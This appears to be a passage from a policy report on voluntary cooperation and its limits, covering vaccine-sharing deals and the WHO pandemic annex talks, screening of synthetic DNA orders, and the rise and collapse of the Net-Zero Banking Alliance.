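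CEPI had the most influence where it supplied much of the money. It gave Moderna only about $1m, for early work, and the US government then spent far more on the company's vaccine. Moderna did not agree to supply COVAX until May 2021. Novavax had promised much more, but production problems delayed its vaccine until demand had fallen. Gavi had paid Novavax nearly $700m in advance, and they later settled a dispute over the money.

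MSF complained in 2019 that CEPI had weakened its access policy after companies objected, leaving the policy without firm rules on prices. CEPI has to negotiate with companies that can often earn more elsewhere, so strict terms may drive them away. But loose terms could leave the public paying for a vaccine that poor countries still can't get.

### Virus samples in exchange for vaccines

Vaccine makers need virus samples from poorer countries, because new diseases often appear there first. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus with the WHO. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian sample, and it expected the vaccine to be too expensive for Indonesians.

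The dispute led to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which the WHO's members adopted in 2011. Under it, countries share samples of flu viruses that might cause a pandemic with a network of laboratories. Between them, manufacturers that use the network pay about $28m a year, roughly half of its running costs. Those that receive samples also sign contracts with the WHO promising supplies in a pandemic. Vaccine makers typically promise about a tenth of their output, partly as donations and partly at affordable prices.

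The yearly payments have strengthened laboratories and disease surveillance in poorer countries. But there has been no flu pandemic since 2011, so nobody knows whether the promised vaccines would arrive or whether governments would block their export as they did in 2021.

The framework covers physical samples but not the genetic sequences that scientists read from them. Companies can increasingly design vaccines from a sequence alone. Chinese scientists published the sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days, without a sample or a contract with the WHO.

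### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

The Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025, would apply a similar exchange to other pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make a fifth of their output of vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO, and donate at least half of that share. Governments left the detailed rules to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and no country can sign the agreement until the WHO's members adopt the annex.

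Governments missed their first deadline in May 2026 and gave themselves another year. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that the ninth round of talks ended in November with considerable progress but no agreement. Negotiators plan to meet again in January, February and March 2027.

Poorer countries want companies to accept binding terms before they receive samples or data. African countries have proposed that countries or regional centres control both. Under the proposal, a manufacturer would have to sign a data agreement with the centre and a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO, according to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026). Algeria, speaking for the African group, said that countries would not trust "a system of access by design and benefit by convenience".

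Many of these countries also want vaccines and drugs during outbreaks, before a pandemic begins. One delegate told Ramakrishnan that developing countries could not accept a duty to share without early benefits and access contracts (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). In February, the South Centre, an organization of developing countries, had similarly objected that a draft would oblige countries to share samples rapidly but leave benefit-sharing voluntary (*Statement to IGWG5 on the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, 2026).

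Richer countries, led in the talks by the European Union, want fast access and fewer conditions on research. The EU proposes connecting existing laboratories and databases under common rules. According to Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, both sides' proposals include legally binding contracts, although Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports that the EU opposes the standard contracts that poorer countries want. The two sides differ over when a user's obligations should begin, and governments also disagree about how much of the contracts the annex should spell out. The EU and other industrialised countries fear that imposing full obligations from the earliest research would burden small companies and lead users to get their data elsewhere.

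Manufacturers want open access to pathogens and data, and no compulsory payments. Their international federation, IFPMA, supports the share of output that the agreement would set aside for the WHO, but warns in its *Statement on PABS Instrument at the seventh meeting* (2026) that further obligations would discourage investment. It also says that the main obstacles to access have consistently been financing, regulation and delivery, not supply. That fairly describes the later part of the COVID-19 pandemic, when some countries had more doses than they could use, but not early 2021, when COVAX could not get enough.

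**Non-profits** disagree about binding contracts linked to access to pathogens. Third World Network, which published Ramakrishnan's report, has long campaigned for them. Knowledge Ecology International, which works on access to medicines, doubts they would give poorer countries much leverage, because a company can often get the same pathogen or sequence from another source. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) proposes that governments enforce sharing when they authorise and buy products. Governments would then not have to prove which sample a company had used, and scientists could exchange data freely.

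Moderna's experience in 2020 supports Love's doubts about controlling access. Cullinan reports Pakistan's delegation's answer that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it. A company may well prefer a reliable supply of samples to a legal dispute during a pandemic, but that preference gives poorer countries less leverage than exclusive control would.

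Love's proposal has a different weakness. The governments with the most power over manufacturers are those of their largest markets, and in 2021 these governments put their own people first. The United States, the largest market, left the WHO in January 2026, so American companies would have to agree to share their output without pressure from their own government. Even a company that has signed a contract cannot deliver if its government blocks exports.

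### Cuts to aid

Gavi and CEPI depend on governments renewing their support every few years. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the United States would stop funding Gavi, which he accused without evidence of ignoring vaccine safety. The United States had provided about $300m a year, or 13 per cent of Gavi's money, according to KSL's *Trump administration unfreezes $600 million for Gavi for global vaccine effort*.

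At a summit that month Gavi sought $11.9bn for 2026 to 2030. Gavi (2025) reported pledges of more than $9bn, but Devex's *Gavi falls around $2.9 billion short* notes that the total included money left over from the COVID-19 response. The Gates Foundation repeated its earlier pledge of $1.6bn. The British and Norwegian governments reduced theirs, according to the Center for Global Development's *Mind the Gap*. Manufacturers offered savings of up to $200m, which was not enough to replace a major donor.

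In July 2026 the US government agreed to release $600m that Congress had approved for Gavi for two fiscal years, after Gavi promised to work towards replacing vaccines that contain a mercury-based preservative. Many studies have found no safety problem with the preservative. The dispute shows how much one large donor can influence a partnership's choice of products. The $600m would fill only about a fifth of the $2.9bn gap, even if none of it was in the earlier total. Gavi (2026) announced that its board had nevertheless kept its targets of reaching 500 million children and preventing eight to nine million deaths by 2030.

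CEPI relies on some of the same governments. Congress had approved as much as $100m a year for it earlier in the decade. Britain, another major funder, is cutting its aid budget from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027. In August 2025 the US health department also began winding down 22 projects worth nearly $500m on mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna makes. CEPI wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. Because mRNA is among the fastest technologies for doing this, the US cuts leave CEPI with more research to fund at a time when its donors have less money to give.

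## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can help prevent a deliberate outbreak by refusing to supply material that somebody could use to build a dangerous virus. Many large companies check their orders voluntarily, and some now want governments to require every supplier to do the same.

A customer, usually a university or a drug company, sends a DNA sequence to a gene synthesis company, which makes the DNA and ships it. Scientists use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, medicines and industrial enzymes. Laboratories can also buy benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the lab.

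In 2002, scientists in New York State built live poliovirus from its published sequence and mail-order DNA, and the virus paralysed or killed mice. Eckard Wimmer, one of the scientists, called the work a warning that terrorists could make a biological weapon without first obtaining the virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) also describes how a Canadian team synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published the work in 2018. Some specialists think the danger is smaller than these experiments suggest, because building a virus takes practical skill that a novice can't learn from written instructions.

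Companies that sell synthetic DNA screen both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and an expert reviews any worrying match. The company also verifies the customer's identity and, if the sequence is dangerous, checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. It can then fill the order, ask more questions, or refuse and alert the authorities.

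### How the firms agreed on a protocol

In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA, which was delivered to a house in London. The story embarrassed the industry, which was already worried about a 2004 US law. The law set a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison for making the smallpox virus without permission, and it defined the virus so broadly that the definition arguably covered the related virus used as a vaccine. A company might therefore help to commit a serious crime by filling an innocent order.

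That summer, seven companies formed a consortium to reduce misuse and to lobby for clearer rules. It depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive. A group of German firms then drafted a code under which experts would examine suspicious orders. The experts' time was expensive. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a purely automatic check against a list of dangerous sequences, which would have been faster and cheaper than expert review but less thorough. Critics objected that many firms already did better, and the two companies withdrew the plan within months.

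In November 2009, GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its protocol included expert review and required members to screen customers, keep records for eight years, refuse and report suspicious orders, and follow the relevant laws. The IGSC's founding statement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, quotes an executive who said the companies had consulted the FBI and other government departments for more than three years.

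The five founders made 80 per cent of all synthesized genes, according to the trade magazine GEN. An agreement among five firms could therefore cover most of the market, much as INPO could gather the head of every American nuclear utility in one room. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) estimates that the consortium's members still have most of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

The consortium's checks on its members are much weaker than INPO's regular inspections. It had 23 members by 2022, and each had to show before joining that it could screen orders, but the consortium required no later test, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022).

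### Why careful firms can lose business

Suppose a firm receives 100,000 orders a year, its software flags 1 per cent of them, and an expert's review of each flagged order costs $200. The reviews cost $200,000 a year, or $2 for each order received. If an order costs $17 to make and sells for $20, the firm earns $1 after paying for screening, while a competitor that skips screening earns $3. The competitor can cut its price to $18.50 and still earn $1.50. If the firm that screens matches that price, it loses 50 cents on every order.

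In 2020, DNA synthesis companies told the US government that screening made up a much larger share of their costs than before, because making DNA had become cheaper but employing experts had not. Firms that screen carelessly can also deliver faster and ask fewer questions, which even honest customers may prefer.

One careless supplier can undo much of what the others achieve. Suppose nine of ten equally large firms each stop 95 per cent of dangerous orders and the tenth doesn't screen. A buyer who picks a firm at random has an 85.5 per cent chance of being stopped, but a buyer who finds the tenth firm will succeed. Screening is therefore close to what Barrett calls a weakest-link good. But the last DNA supplier, unlike the last firm in the earlier assurance problem, may gain by staying out, since it can win customers from the firms that screen. Those firms need every supplier to take part,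 yet they are also tempted to free ride.

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson et al., 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide publicly show that they screen orders. The share of DNA sold that is screened is probably much higher, because large producers tend to screen, and some small ones may do so without announcing it. Still, researchers interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by their suppliers, largely because few of those countries have clear rules.

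Screening has some value even when not all suppliers do it, because an offender may not know which companies are careless, and screening is only one of several obstacles to making a weapon. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit funder, aims for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026). It also wants to keep potential offenders uncertain about which suppliers might fill a dangerous order.

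Membership of the consortium does not guarantee that a firm will stop such an order. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered DNA from the 1918 influenza virus. Twelve of the 13 consortium members shipped it, as did 24 of the 25 other suppliers. The testers had made their orders hard to recognise, so the result doesn't show how members handle more obvious ones. Regular tests of this kind could have exposed the weakness earlier.

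### What governments and non-profits added

In October 2010 the US health department issued screening guidance that drew on the industry's own protocols. Officials kept it voluntary because they could update guidance more easily than a law and would not need to create a regulator. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a non-profit research centre, found that most firms followed the guidance. It added that federally funded researchers bought so much DNA that requiring them, as a condition of their grants, to use suppliers that screen would give firms a strong incentive to do so.

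The government adopted this idea in 2024. Under a new framework, federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that declared they followed its screening rules. The requirement was due to start in April 2025, but in January President Trump revoked the order behind it. In May he ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024 for suppliers of synthetic DNA and their customers. The guidance also covers benchtop machines that make DNA. An international technical standard for screening appeared the same year, but no country has to adopt it.

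The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the charity behind the uranium reserve in Kazakhstan, helped to create the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which works across borders. The charity and the World Economic Forum had called for a common screening system in 2020, and IBBIS began work in Geneva in 2024. IBBIS offers free screening software, which a small supplier can use instead of buying or writing its own, and brings companies and specialists together to agree on standards. Its founders chose Switzerland partly so that other countries would not see it as an arm of any one government.

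Besides cost, companies worry about confidentiality, because an order may reveal a customer's unpatented drug. SecureDNA, another free system, therefore encrypts both the orders and the database of dangerous sequences before comparing them. Consortium members also share a database of regulated pathogens.

Free software makes screening cheaper, but suppliers still have to pay people to review matches and question customers. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which describes the software that IBBIS now runs, concludes that suppliers need further incentives, particularly outside the United States. IBBIS cannot penalise companies that ignore it.

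### Testing the software against AI-designed proteins

Screening software mostly looks for resemblance to known threats. AI can now help scientists to design proteins whose sequences differ from those found in nature, which is useful for making medicines but could make a harmful protein harder to recognise. Researchers at Microsoft worked with four synthesis companies and other specialists to find out whether existing software could detect harmful proteins redesigned in this way. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

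Researchers used AI to design more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through screening software. Thousands passed undetected, according to Microsoft's summary of the paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). The researchers then worked with the software's developers on a fix, which suppliers began using. In a second trial, the updated software caught 97 per cent of the variants the researchers considered most dangerous, GlobalSpec reports.

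The 97 per cent figure covers only some of the 75,000 variants, and even one working variant among the remaining 3 per cent could matter. The researchers predicted how the proteins would behave but did not make them, so nobody knows how many would be harmful. Zakaria and colleagues add that in later tests the updated programs still differed in how well they detected redesigned sequences.

Other scientists needed the data to check the study, but publishing all of it might have helped someone misuse the method. *Science* accepted an arrangement in which IBBIS controls access to the sensitive data and code. IBBIS reviews each applicant's identity and purpose, and approved users must sign an agreement about what they may do with the material. The most hazardous material has the tightest restrictions. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to maintain the arrangement.

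This arrangement gave each participant a job it was suited to. The companies could repair their own systems, the journal could insist that qualified scientists have some way to check the results, and IBBIS, which sells neither DNA nor software, could judge applications. However, the arrangement slows independent checking, and scientists have to trust IBBIS to treat applicants fairly.

### Binding rules in late 2026

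The White House issued its replacement for the 2024 framework on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) explains that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and verify screening systems, instead of relying mainly on suppliers' own declarations. New benchtop machines will generally have to block any job that a verified system has not authorised.

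Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole university, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). This gives universities a reason to supervise purchases. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

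The policy's main gap is research done without federal funding. The charity's article, *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, estimates that this makes up about 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and private customers may find it simplest to screen everybody, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to start. A later president could also change the policy without Congress's approval.

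Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that screening doesn't address every way of obtaining a dangerous pathogen and called for more spending on vaccines and hospitals too, as Wang (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

Governments elsewhere have also proposed rules that would cover privately funded work.

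| Place | Measure | Who would have to comply | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | November 2026 policy | Federally funded researchers and their suppliers | Issued, in full force from October 2027 |
| United States | Senate bill S. 3741 | Private firms as well | Not passed |
| European Union | Biotech Act | All businesses making or selling synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed, with adoption expected in 2027 |
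| United Kingdom | 2024 guidance | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Published |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers | Stalled |

The European Commission proposed its act in December 2025, arguing that differing or missing national rules raise costs, put some competitors at a disadvantage and weaken prevention. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5 per cent of their annual worldwide revenue. Screening is one part of a broad law to support the biotechnology industry, so disputes over other parts could delay the screening rules, much as a disagreement over genetically modified organisms stalled New Zealand's bill.

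American rules can also reach foreign suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, estimate that the United States buys 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA. Foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep those customers, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade ban made staying outside the treaty expensive. They think a law covering all American buyers could affect about half of the world's orders. China has no national screening rules, but some of its largest suppliers, including BGI, already belong to the consortium.

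Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the Senate bill in January 2026, and members of both parties support a House bill, H.R. 10197. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine the two and pass the result early in 2027. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and this one ends in January 2027, so supporters will probably have to reintroduce them.

Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks, two American biotechnology companies, have backed legislation on screening. In June 2026 the heads of the major AI companies signed an open letter with scientists and former officials to ask Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory (GEN, 2026). The AI companies test whether their own models could help someone make a biological weapon, and screening by DNA suppliers would give them a second line of defence at little cost to themselves.

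Opponents have mostly objected to the form of particular rules. In 2021 a trade group, the Maryland Tech Council, helped oppose a state bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate because companies would otherwise face different laws in different states. The bill's sponsors withdrew it. Researchers worry about delays and paperwork. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology supports the November policy but expects it to create a lot of work for universities' biosafety staff.

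The companies that ask for regulation already pay to screen, so a rule for all companies would cost them little and would stop careless competitors from undercutting them. In the example above, the competitor would lose its $2 saving on each order. DuPont had a similar reason to support an international treaty on CFCs once it expected restrictions at home.

Large firms' interests may differ from the public's over the details of the rules. These firms can spread the cost of compliance over more orders, so they may favour rules that small competitors cannot afford. Mehta and Hopkins call this a risk of regulatory capture, in which established firms shape regulation to suit themselves. They recommend public standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that small suppliers need not build their own systems. AEI argues that uniform standards would help prevent capture. Whether they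 do depends on who writes them and whether NIST tests large suppliers as strictly as small ones.

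## Banks that promised net zero

In April 2021 a group of banks formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance and voluntarily committed to align their lending and investment with net zero by 2050. Net zero is the point at which the world adds no more greenhouse gas to the atmosphere than it removes. The alliance peaked at about 140 banks in 2024 and closed in October 2025.

A bank's own offices emit much less than the companies it lends to, whose emissions are called the bank's "financed emissions". The bank can reduce these by withdrawing credit from polluters (divestment) or by pressing borrowers to pollute less (engagement).

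### What members had to do

The UN Environment Programme's finance initiative, a partnership with banks, insurers and investors, ran the alliance's secretariat. Each bank had 18 months after joining to publish its first targets for 2030, starting with the sectors where it could make the most difference. Within three years, its targets had to cover all or most of nine sectors, including coal, oil and gas, power generation, steel and transport. Deutsche Bank, for example, set targets for oil and gas, power generation, transport and steel.

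A third party had to validate the targets within four years. This was usually the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which the environmental groups WWF and the World Resources Institute founded with two other organisations. Validation did not cover whether a bank met its target, and banks reported their own progress. The alliance could remove a bank that stopped reporting, but it had no clear penalty for one that reported honestly and missed its target. In MIT Sloan's *Banks' climate pledges don't add up to change, research finds*, the economist Emil Verner says banks can "almost write their own report cards".

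In 2022 Race to Zero, the UN-backed campaign that accredited the alliance's pledges, set tougher criteria for phasing out coal, oil and gas. Some American banks threatened to leave the alliance because of the legal risks, and its parent group stopped requiring members to meet the campaign's criteria. Triodos, a Dutch bank in the alliance, called this "disappointing and discouraging".

Members also had a strong reason to free ride. Suppose a bank gives up €1m in earnings by refusing to lend to an oil company. If a competitor makes the loan instead, the oil company emits just as much. Alliance members held a little over 40 per cent of the world's banking assets, so a borrower they turned away could try many other lenders. Banks also lost little by staying outside the alliance, since it had nothing like the ozone treaty's trade ban.

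### How a selection effect can mislead

Banks chose whether to join, so a simple comparison of members with non-members can make membership appear to cause cuts in lending that would have happened anyway. Suppose ten banks each lend €10bn to oil companies. Five have been reducing this lending by 5 per cent a year because their customers' oilfields are running out, while the other five have kept theirs steady. The first five sign a climate pledge, which requires no change in their plans because they already expect their oil lending to keep falling.

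| Oil lending per bank | Three years before the pledge | At signing | Three years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks that sign | €11.7bn | €10bn | €8.6bn |
| Banks that don't | €10bn | €10bn | €10bn |

Three years after signing, members lend 14 per cent less than non-members, although no bank changed its plans. The first column shows that members' lending was already falling at the same rate before they signed. A researcher who looked only at the last column might wrongly credit the pledge with the whole difference.

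In Europe the bias ran the other way. Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, studied 331 banking groups in the euro area, 34 of which had joined the alliance. The members were much larger, with average assets of €446bn against about €30bn for the others. In 2018, well before the alliance existed, mining (including oil and gas) made up 1.39 per cent of the members' worldwide lending, compared with 0.47 per cent for the others. Someone who compared the two groups only after 2021 could therefore have wrongly concluded that joining made banks triple the share of their lending that went to mining.

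### What European loan records showed

The three economists followed individual banks and borrowers from 2018 to 2023 using the European Central Bank's credit register, which covers nearly all bank lending to companies in the euro area. They also used supervisory records of worldwide lending, because more than three-quarters of these banks' mining loans went to companies outside the euro area.

In an earlier version of the study, Sastry and colleagues found that members had reduced lending to the sectors they targeted by about 20 per cent after joining. But The Japan Times (2024) reported that the decline was the same at banks that had made no such commitment. Companies in these sectors may simply have wanted to borrow less.

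To separate the pledge's effect from other causes, the economists made three comparisons at once: before joining with after, members with non-members, and targeted sectors with others. The table shows why they needed all three. Its figures for members are close to the study's estimates, but those for non-members are invented.

| Change in lending | Targeted sectors | Other sectors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
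| Members | −20% | −7% | 13 points |
| Non-members | −18% | −5% | 13 points |

In this example, members cut lending to targeted sectors by two points more than non-members did. But they also cut their other lending by two points more, perhaps because large banks were shrinking generally. Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves zero, so the example shows no effect from the pledge.

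The most demanding test compared loans that members and non-members made to the same company in the same year, which largely removes differences in how much companies wanted to borrow. In this comparison, members' lending to targeted sectors rose slightly relative to non-members', and the economists could rule out a cut of more than about 2.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Members were also about three percentage points more likely than other banks to lend to new customers in those sectors. They did not charge polluters noticeably higher interest.

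The evidence on engagement is less precise. Companies whose main bank had joined were no more likely to set a validated climate target. However, fewer than 200 of the roughly 1.4 million companies in the sample had such a target by 2023, and most of the rest were probably too small to consider one. Using verified emissions for 844 matches with companies in the EU's carbon market, the economists estimated that a main bank's membership reduced emissions by about 1 per cent. The plausible range ran from a 7 per cent fall to a 6 per cent rise. The results therefore give no sign that engagement worked, but they do not rule out a reduction large enough to matter.

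The same is true of renewable energy. The economists identified renewable projects by searching the names of power projects for words such as "solar" and "wind" in several languages. Members' lending to these projects grew a little faster than other banks', but once the economists controlled for the banks' characteristics, the estimate was consistent with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of more than half.

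After banks joined, their overall sustainability rating from MSCI, a company whose scores investors use, rose by about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, and their environmental score rose by almost 0.8. A higher rating can attract investors. But this result has the same weakness as the 20 per cent fall in lending, because the economists looked only at members. Other banks' ratings may have risen too.

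The study also covers at most two and a half years after banks joined, while their first targets were for 2030. A bank that planned to cut its lending late in the decade would therefore look like one that planned to do nothing. Ten of the 34 members had not yet set a target by September 2023. The comparison would also miss the members' influence if non-members had copied their policies, perhaps because regulators or customers had come to expect such policies.

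### Why another study found a cut in lending

Kacperczyk and Peydró (2024), in *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel*, reached a different conclusion about an earlier group of 27 banks, which joined the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) between 2015 and 2018, when few banks had made climate promises. They looked at syndicated loans, large loans that several banks make together, and identified companies that had borrowed from these banks between 2000 and 2012. Because these companies borrowed before the banks made their pledges, they could not have chosen their banks because of the pledges.

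Among companies tied to a bank that made a pledge, those with higher emissions lost credit. A company that emitted about 14 times as much as another ended with roughly 5.5 per cent less debt, after allowing for the corresponding difference among companies without such ties. Nearly all of the difference was in bank loans, which the companies did not fully replace from other lenders. Compared with other banks lending to the same company at the same time, banks that had made pledges were less likely to take part in loans to high emitters.

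The result is fairly strong but has limits. The effect on total debt shrank and lost statistical significance when the researchers compared only companies in the same narrowly defined industry, which suggests that much of the credit moved between industries. SBTi had no formal method for measuring financed emissions until 2022, so the early pledges did not clearly require banks to change their lending. ING joined in 2015 but did not announce until 2018 that it would steer its €500bn loan book towards the Paris climate goals. The researchers acknowledge that these banks may have worried more than others about lending to companies that future climate laws could ruin. If so, they might have cut this lending even without a pledge.

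After losing credit, high emitters tied to these banks reduced their investment by about 4 per cent relative to the comparison group, but their emissions did not fall relative to that group over the next three years. Their environmental ratings improved, mainly because they communicated more about opportunities such as clean technology. This apparently did not sway the banks, which cut credit most to high emitters that had announced their own climate pledges.

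A third study found no lasting effect. *Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks' Climate Commitments* (Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2024) followed 59 large banks and examined three older schemes that asked them to consider or disclose environmental risks. In the August 2026 version of the paper, banks on average shifted lending away from high-emission industries whether or not they had signed up to a scheme. In the few cases where signing seemed to make a difference, the effect was temporary or disappeared under further tests.

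| Study | Pledge | Lending examined | Measure of pollution | Effect on lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kacperczyk and Peydró | SBTi, joined 2015–2018 | Syndicated loans worldwide, 2013–2018 | Each company's emissions | Less credit for high emitters |
| Sastry and colleagues | Net-Zero Banking Alliance, from 2021 | Nearly all euro-area company loans, 2018–2023, and worldwide lending by sector | Sectors the bank had targeted | None found |
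| Hale and colleagues | Three older schemes | Syndicated loans worldwide, 2015–2022 | Average emissions of the industry in each country | None that lasted |

The type of loan explains some of the disagreement. Syndicated loans make up less than 15 per cent of European banks' portfolios and go mostly to large companies whose emissions are easier to see. A bank could withdraw from a few conspicuous loans without changing the rest of its business. But the type of loan cannot explain all of the disagreement, because Hale and colleagues also studied syndicated loans.

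They gave every company in an industry and country the same emissions score, which avoided relying on companies' own reports. But if a bank moved its money from a dirty steelmaker to a cleaner one in the same country, their data would show no change. Kacperczyk and Peydró could detect such a move, although many of their emissions figures came from companies' voluntary reports or estimates.

They put more weight on timing. A bank that made a climate promise in 2015 stood out, and probably meant it. By 2021 most large European banks were joining, including many with no plan to treat polluters differently. The studies are therefore compatible, because an early pledge may be a better sign of commitment than one that nearly every large bank signs.

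### How the alliance came apart

Antitrust law lets a bank refuse to lend to coal companies, but it can prohibit competing banks from agreeing to do so. In October 2022 a group of Republican state attorneys general began investigating the six largest American banks over their membership in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Republicans in Congress also accused climate alliances of colluding to deprive fossil-fuel companies of money.

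The alliance's defence was that each bank set its own targets and chose its own customers. This was easier to argue because the alliance required so little. An agreement to fine members that financed new oilfields would have reduced the temptation to free ride, but it would have looked much more like an illegal boycott. No court ruled on the alliance before it closed. The finding that European members cut lending no more than other banks did makes it harder to argue that the alliance deprived fossil-fuel companies of credit.

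Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance on 6 December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. By 7 January 2025 the other five of the six largest American banks had left too. Canada's biggest banks and several Japanese ones followed in the next few months.

In April 2025 the remaining members weakened the alliance's rules. Banks no longer had to align their lending with limiting global warming to 1.5°C, and could aim for "well below" 2°C. The Daily Climate's *Banks revise climate goals as shift toward net-zero stalls globally* reports that more than 80 per cent of members voted, that 90 per cent of those supported the changes, and that the alliance hoped to attract banks from countries with less ambitious climate policies. According to ESG News' *Net Zero Banking Alliance Eases Climate Rules, Retreats from 1.5°C Target*, Shargiil Bashir of First Abu Dhabi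 Bank said some industries were not changing as expected because technology or government policy was moving too slowly.

Banks kept leaving after the alliance eased its rules. HSBC left in July, and Barclays and UBS in August. The alliance suspended its activities on 27 August. On 3 October its roughly 120 remaining members voted to end it as a membership organisation and keep only its guidance.

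### The sister alliances and what remains

The banks' alliance was one of several under the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero, an umbrella group launched in 2021. The insurers' alliance failed first. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, left in March 2023, citing antitrust risk. In May, 23 American attorneys general wrote to the members questioning whether their commitments were legal, and more than half of the members soon left. In 2024, the UN Environment Programme replaced the alliance with a discussion forum that requires no commitments from insurers.

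Vanguard, one of the world's largest fund managers, left the asset managers' alliance in December 2022. BlackRock, the largest, left in January 2025, and the alliance suspended its work within days. It later announced plans to resume in 2026 with a looser commitment. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states had sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shareholdings in coal companies to reduce coal production. The states cited the firms' membership of climate groups as part of their evidence. All three firms denied the accusation.

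Banks that still want to set targets can use the alliance's guidance, published by its former host, UNEP FI. The guidance covers, for example, how to count emissions when a bank helps a company sell bonds instead of lending to it directly. A bank that wants outside approval can apply to SBTi, whose *Financial Institutions Net-Zero Standard* is also voluntary and is separate from the alliance. The standard covers lending, investment, insurance and capital markets, and requires targets consistent with net zero by 2050.

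Large banks' published climate policies were already weak when the alliance was breaking up. The TPI Centre, a research group at the London School of Economics, assessed 36 of the largest banks against 77 questions about their climate policies. The average bank met 18 per cent of the criteria and the best about a third, according to TPI Centre's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds*. Ninety-five per cent of the scores had not changed in a year, and most banks that had updated their policies had weakened what they disclosed. TPI Centre's *State of the banking transition 2025* (2025) adds that banks' targets covered only a limited set of sectors and activities. These scores measure what banks publish, so they cannot show whether banks that left the alliance changed their lending.

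### Politics, profit or design

Political pressure best explains when the alliance collapsed. The six American banks left within five weeks, between the presidential election and the inauguration, and insurers had left their own alliance just as quickly when state attorneys general put pressure on them. HSBC, Barclays and UBS, which also left, are European but do substantial business in the United States. Political pressure explains the alliance's lack of results less well. The lending data end in 2023, when there was already pressure but most members had not left, and they cover euro-area banks, which were less exposed to American state officials.

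Levy and Kaplan (2025), in *Banks retreat from climate change commitments*, put more weight on business reasons, arguing that net-zero alliances never made much commercial sense. Members kept finding new customers in the sectors they had promised to clean up, which supports this argument. Where emitting carbon costs a company little, lending to a polluter can remain profitable for decades, and a bank that refuses gives up that income.

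Other evidence complicates the business explanation. In *The Economics of Net Zero Banking*, Morse and Sastry (2025) review the research and conclude that financing the move to clean energy can help banks grow and become more profitable. Kacperczyk and Peydró found no significant fall in profits at the banks that made early pledges. Lending to a wind farm may well make commercial sense, but that gives a bank little reason to turn down an oil company. A carbon price would give all banks, including those that made no pledge, a stronger reason to refuse the oil company, because it would make the company a riskier borrower.

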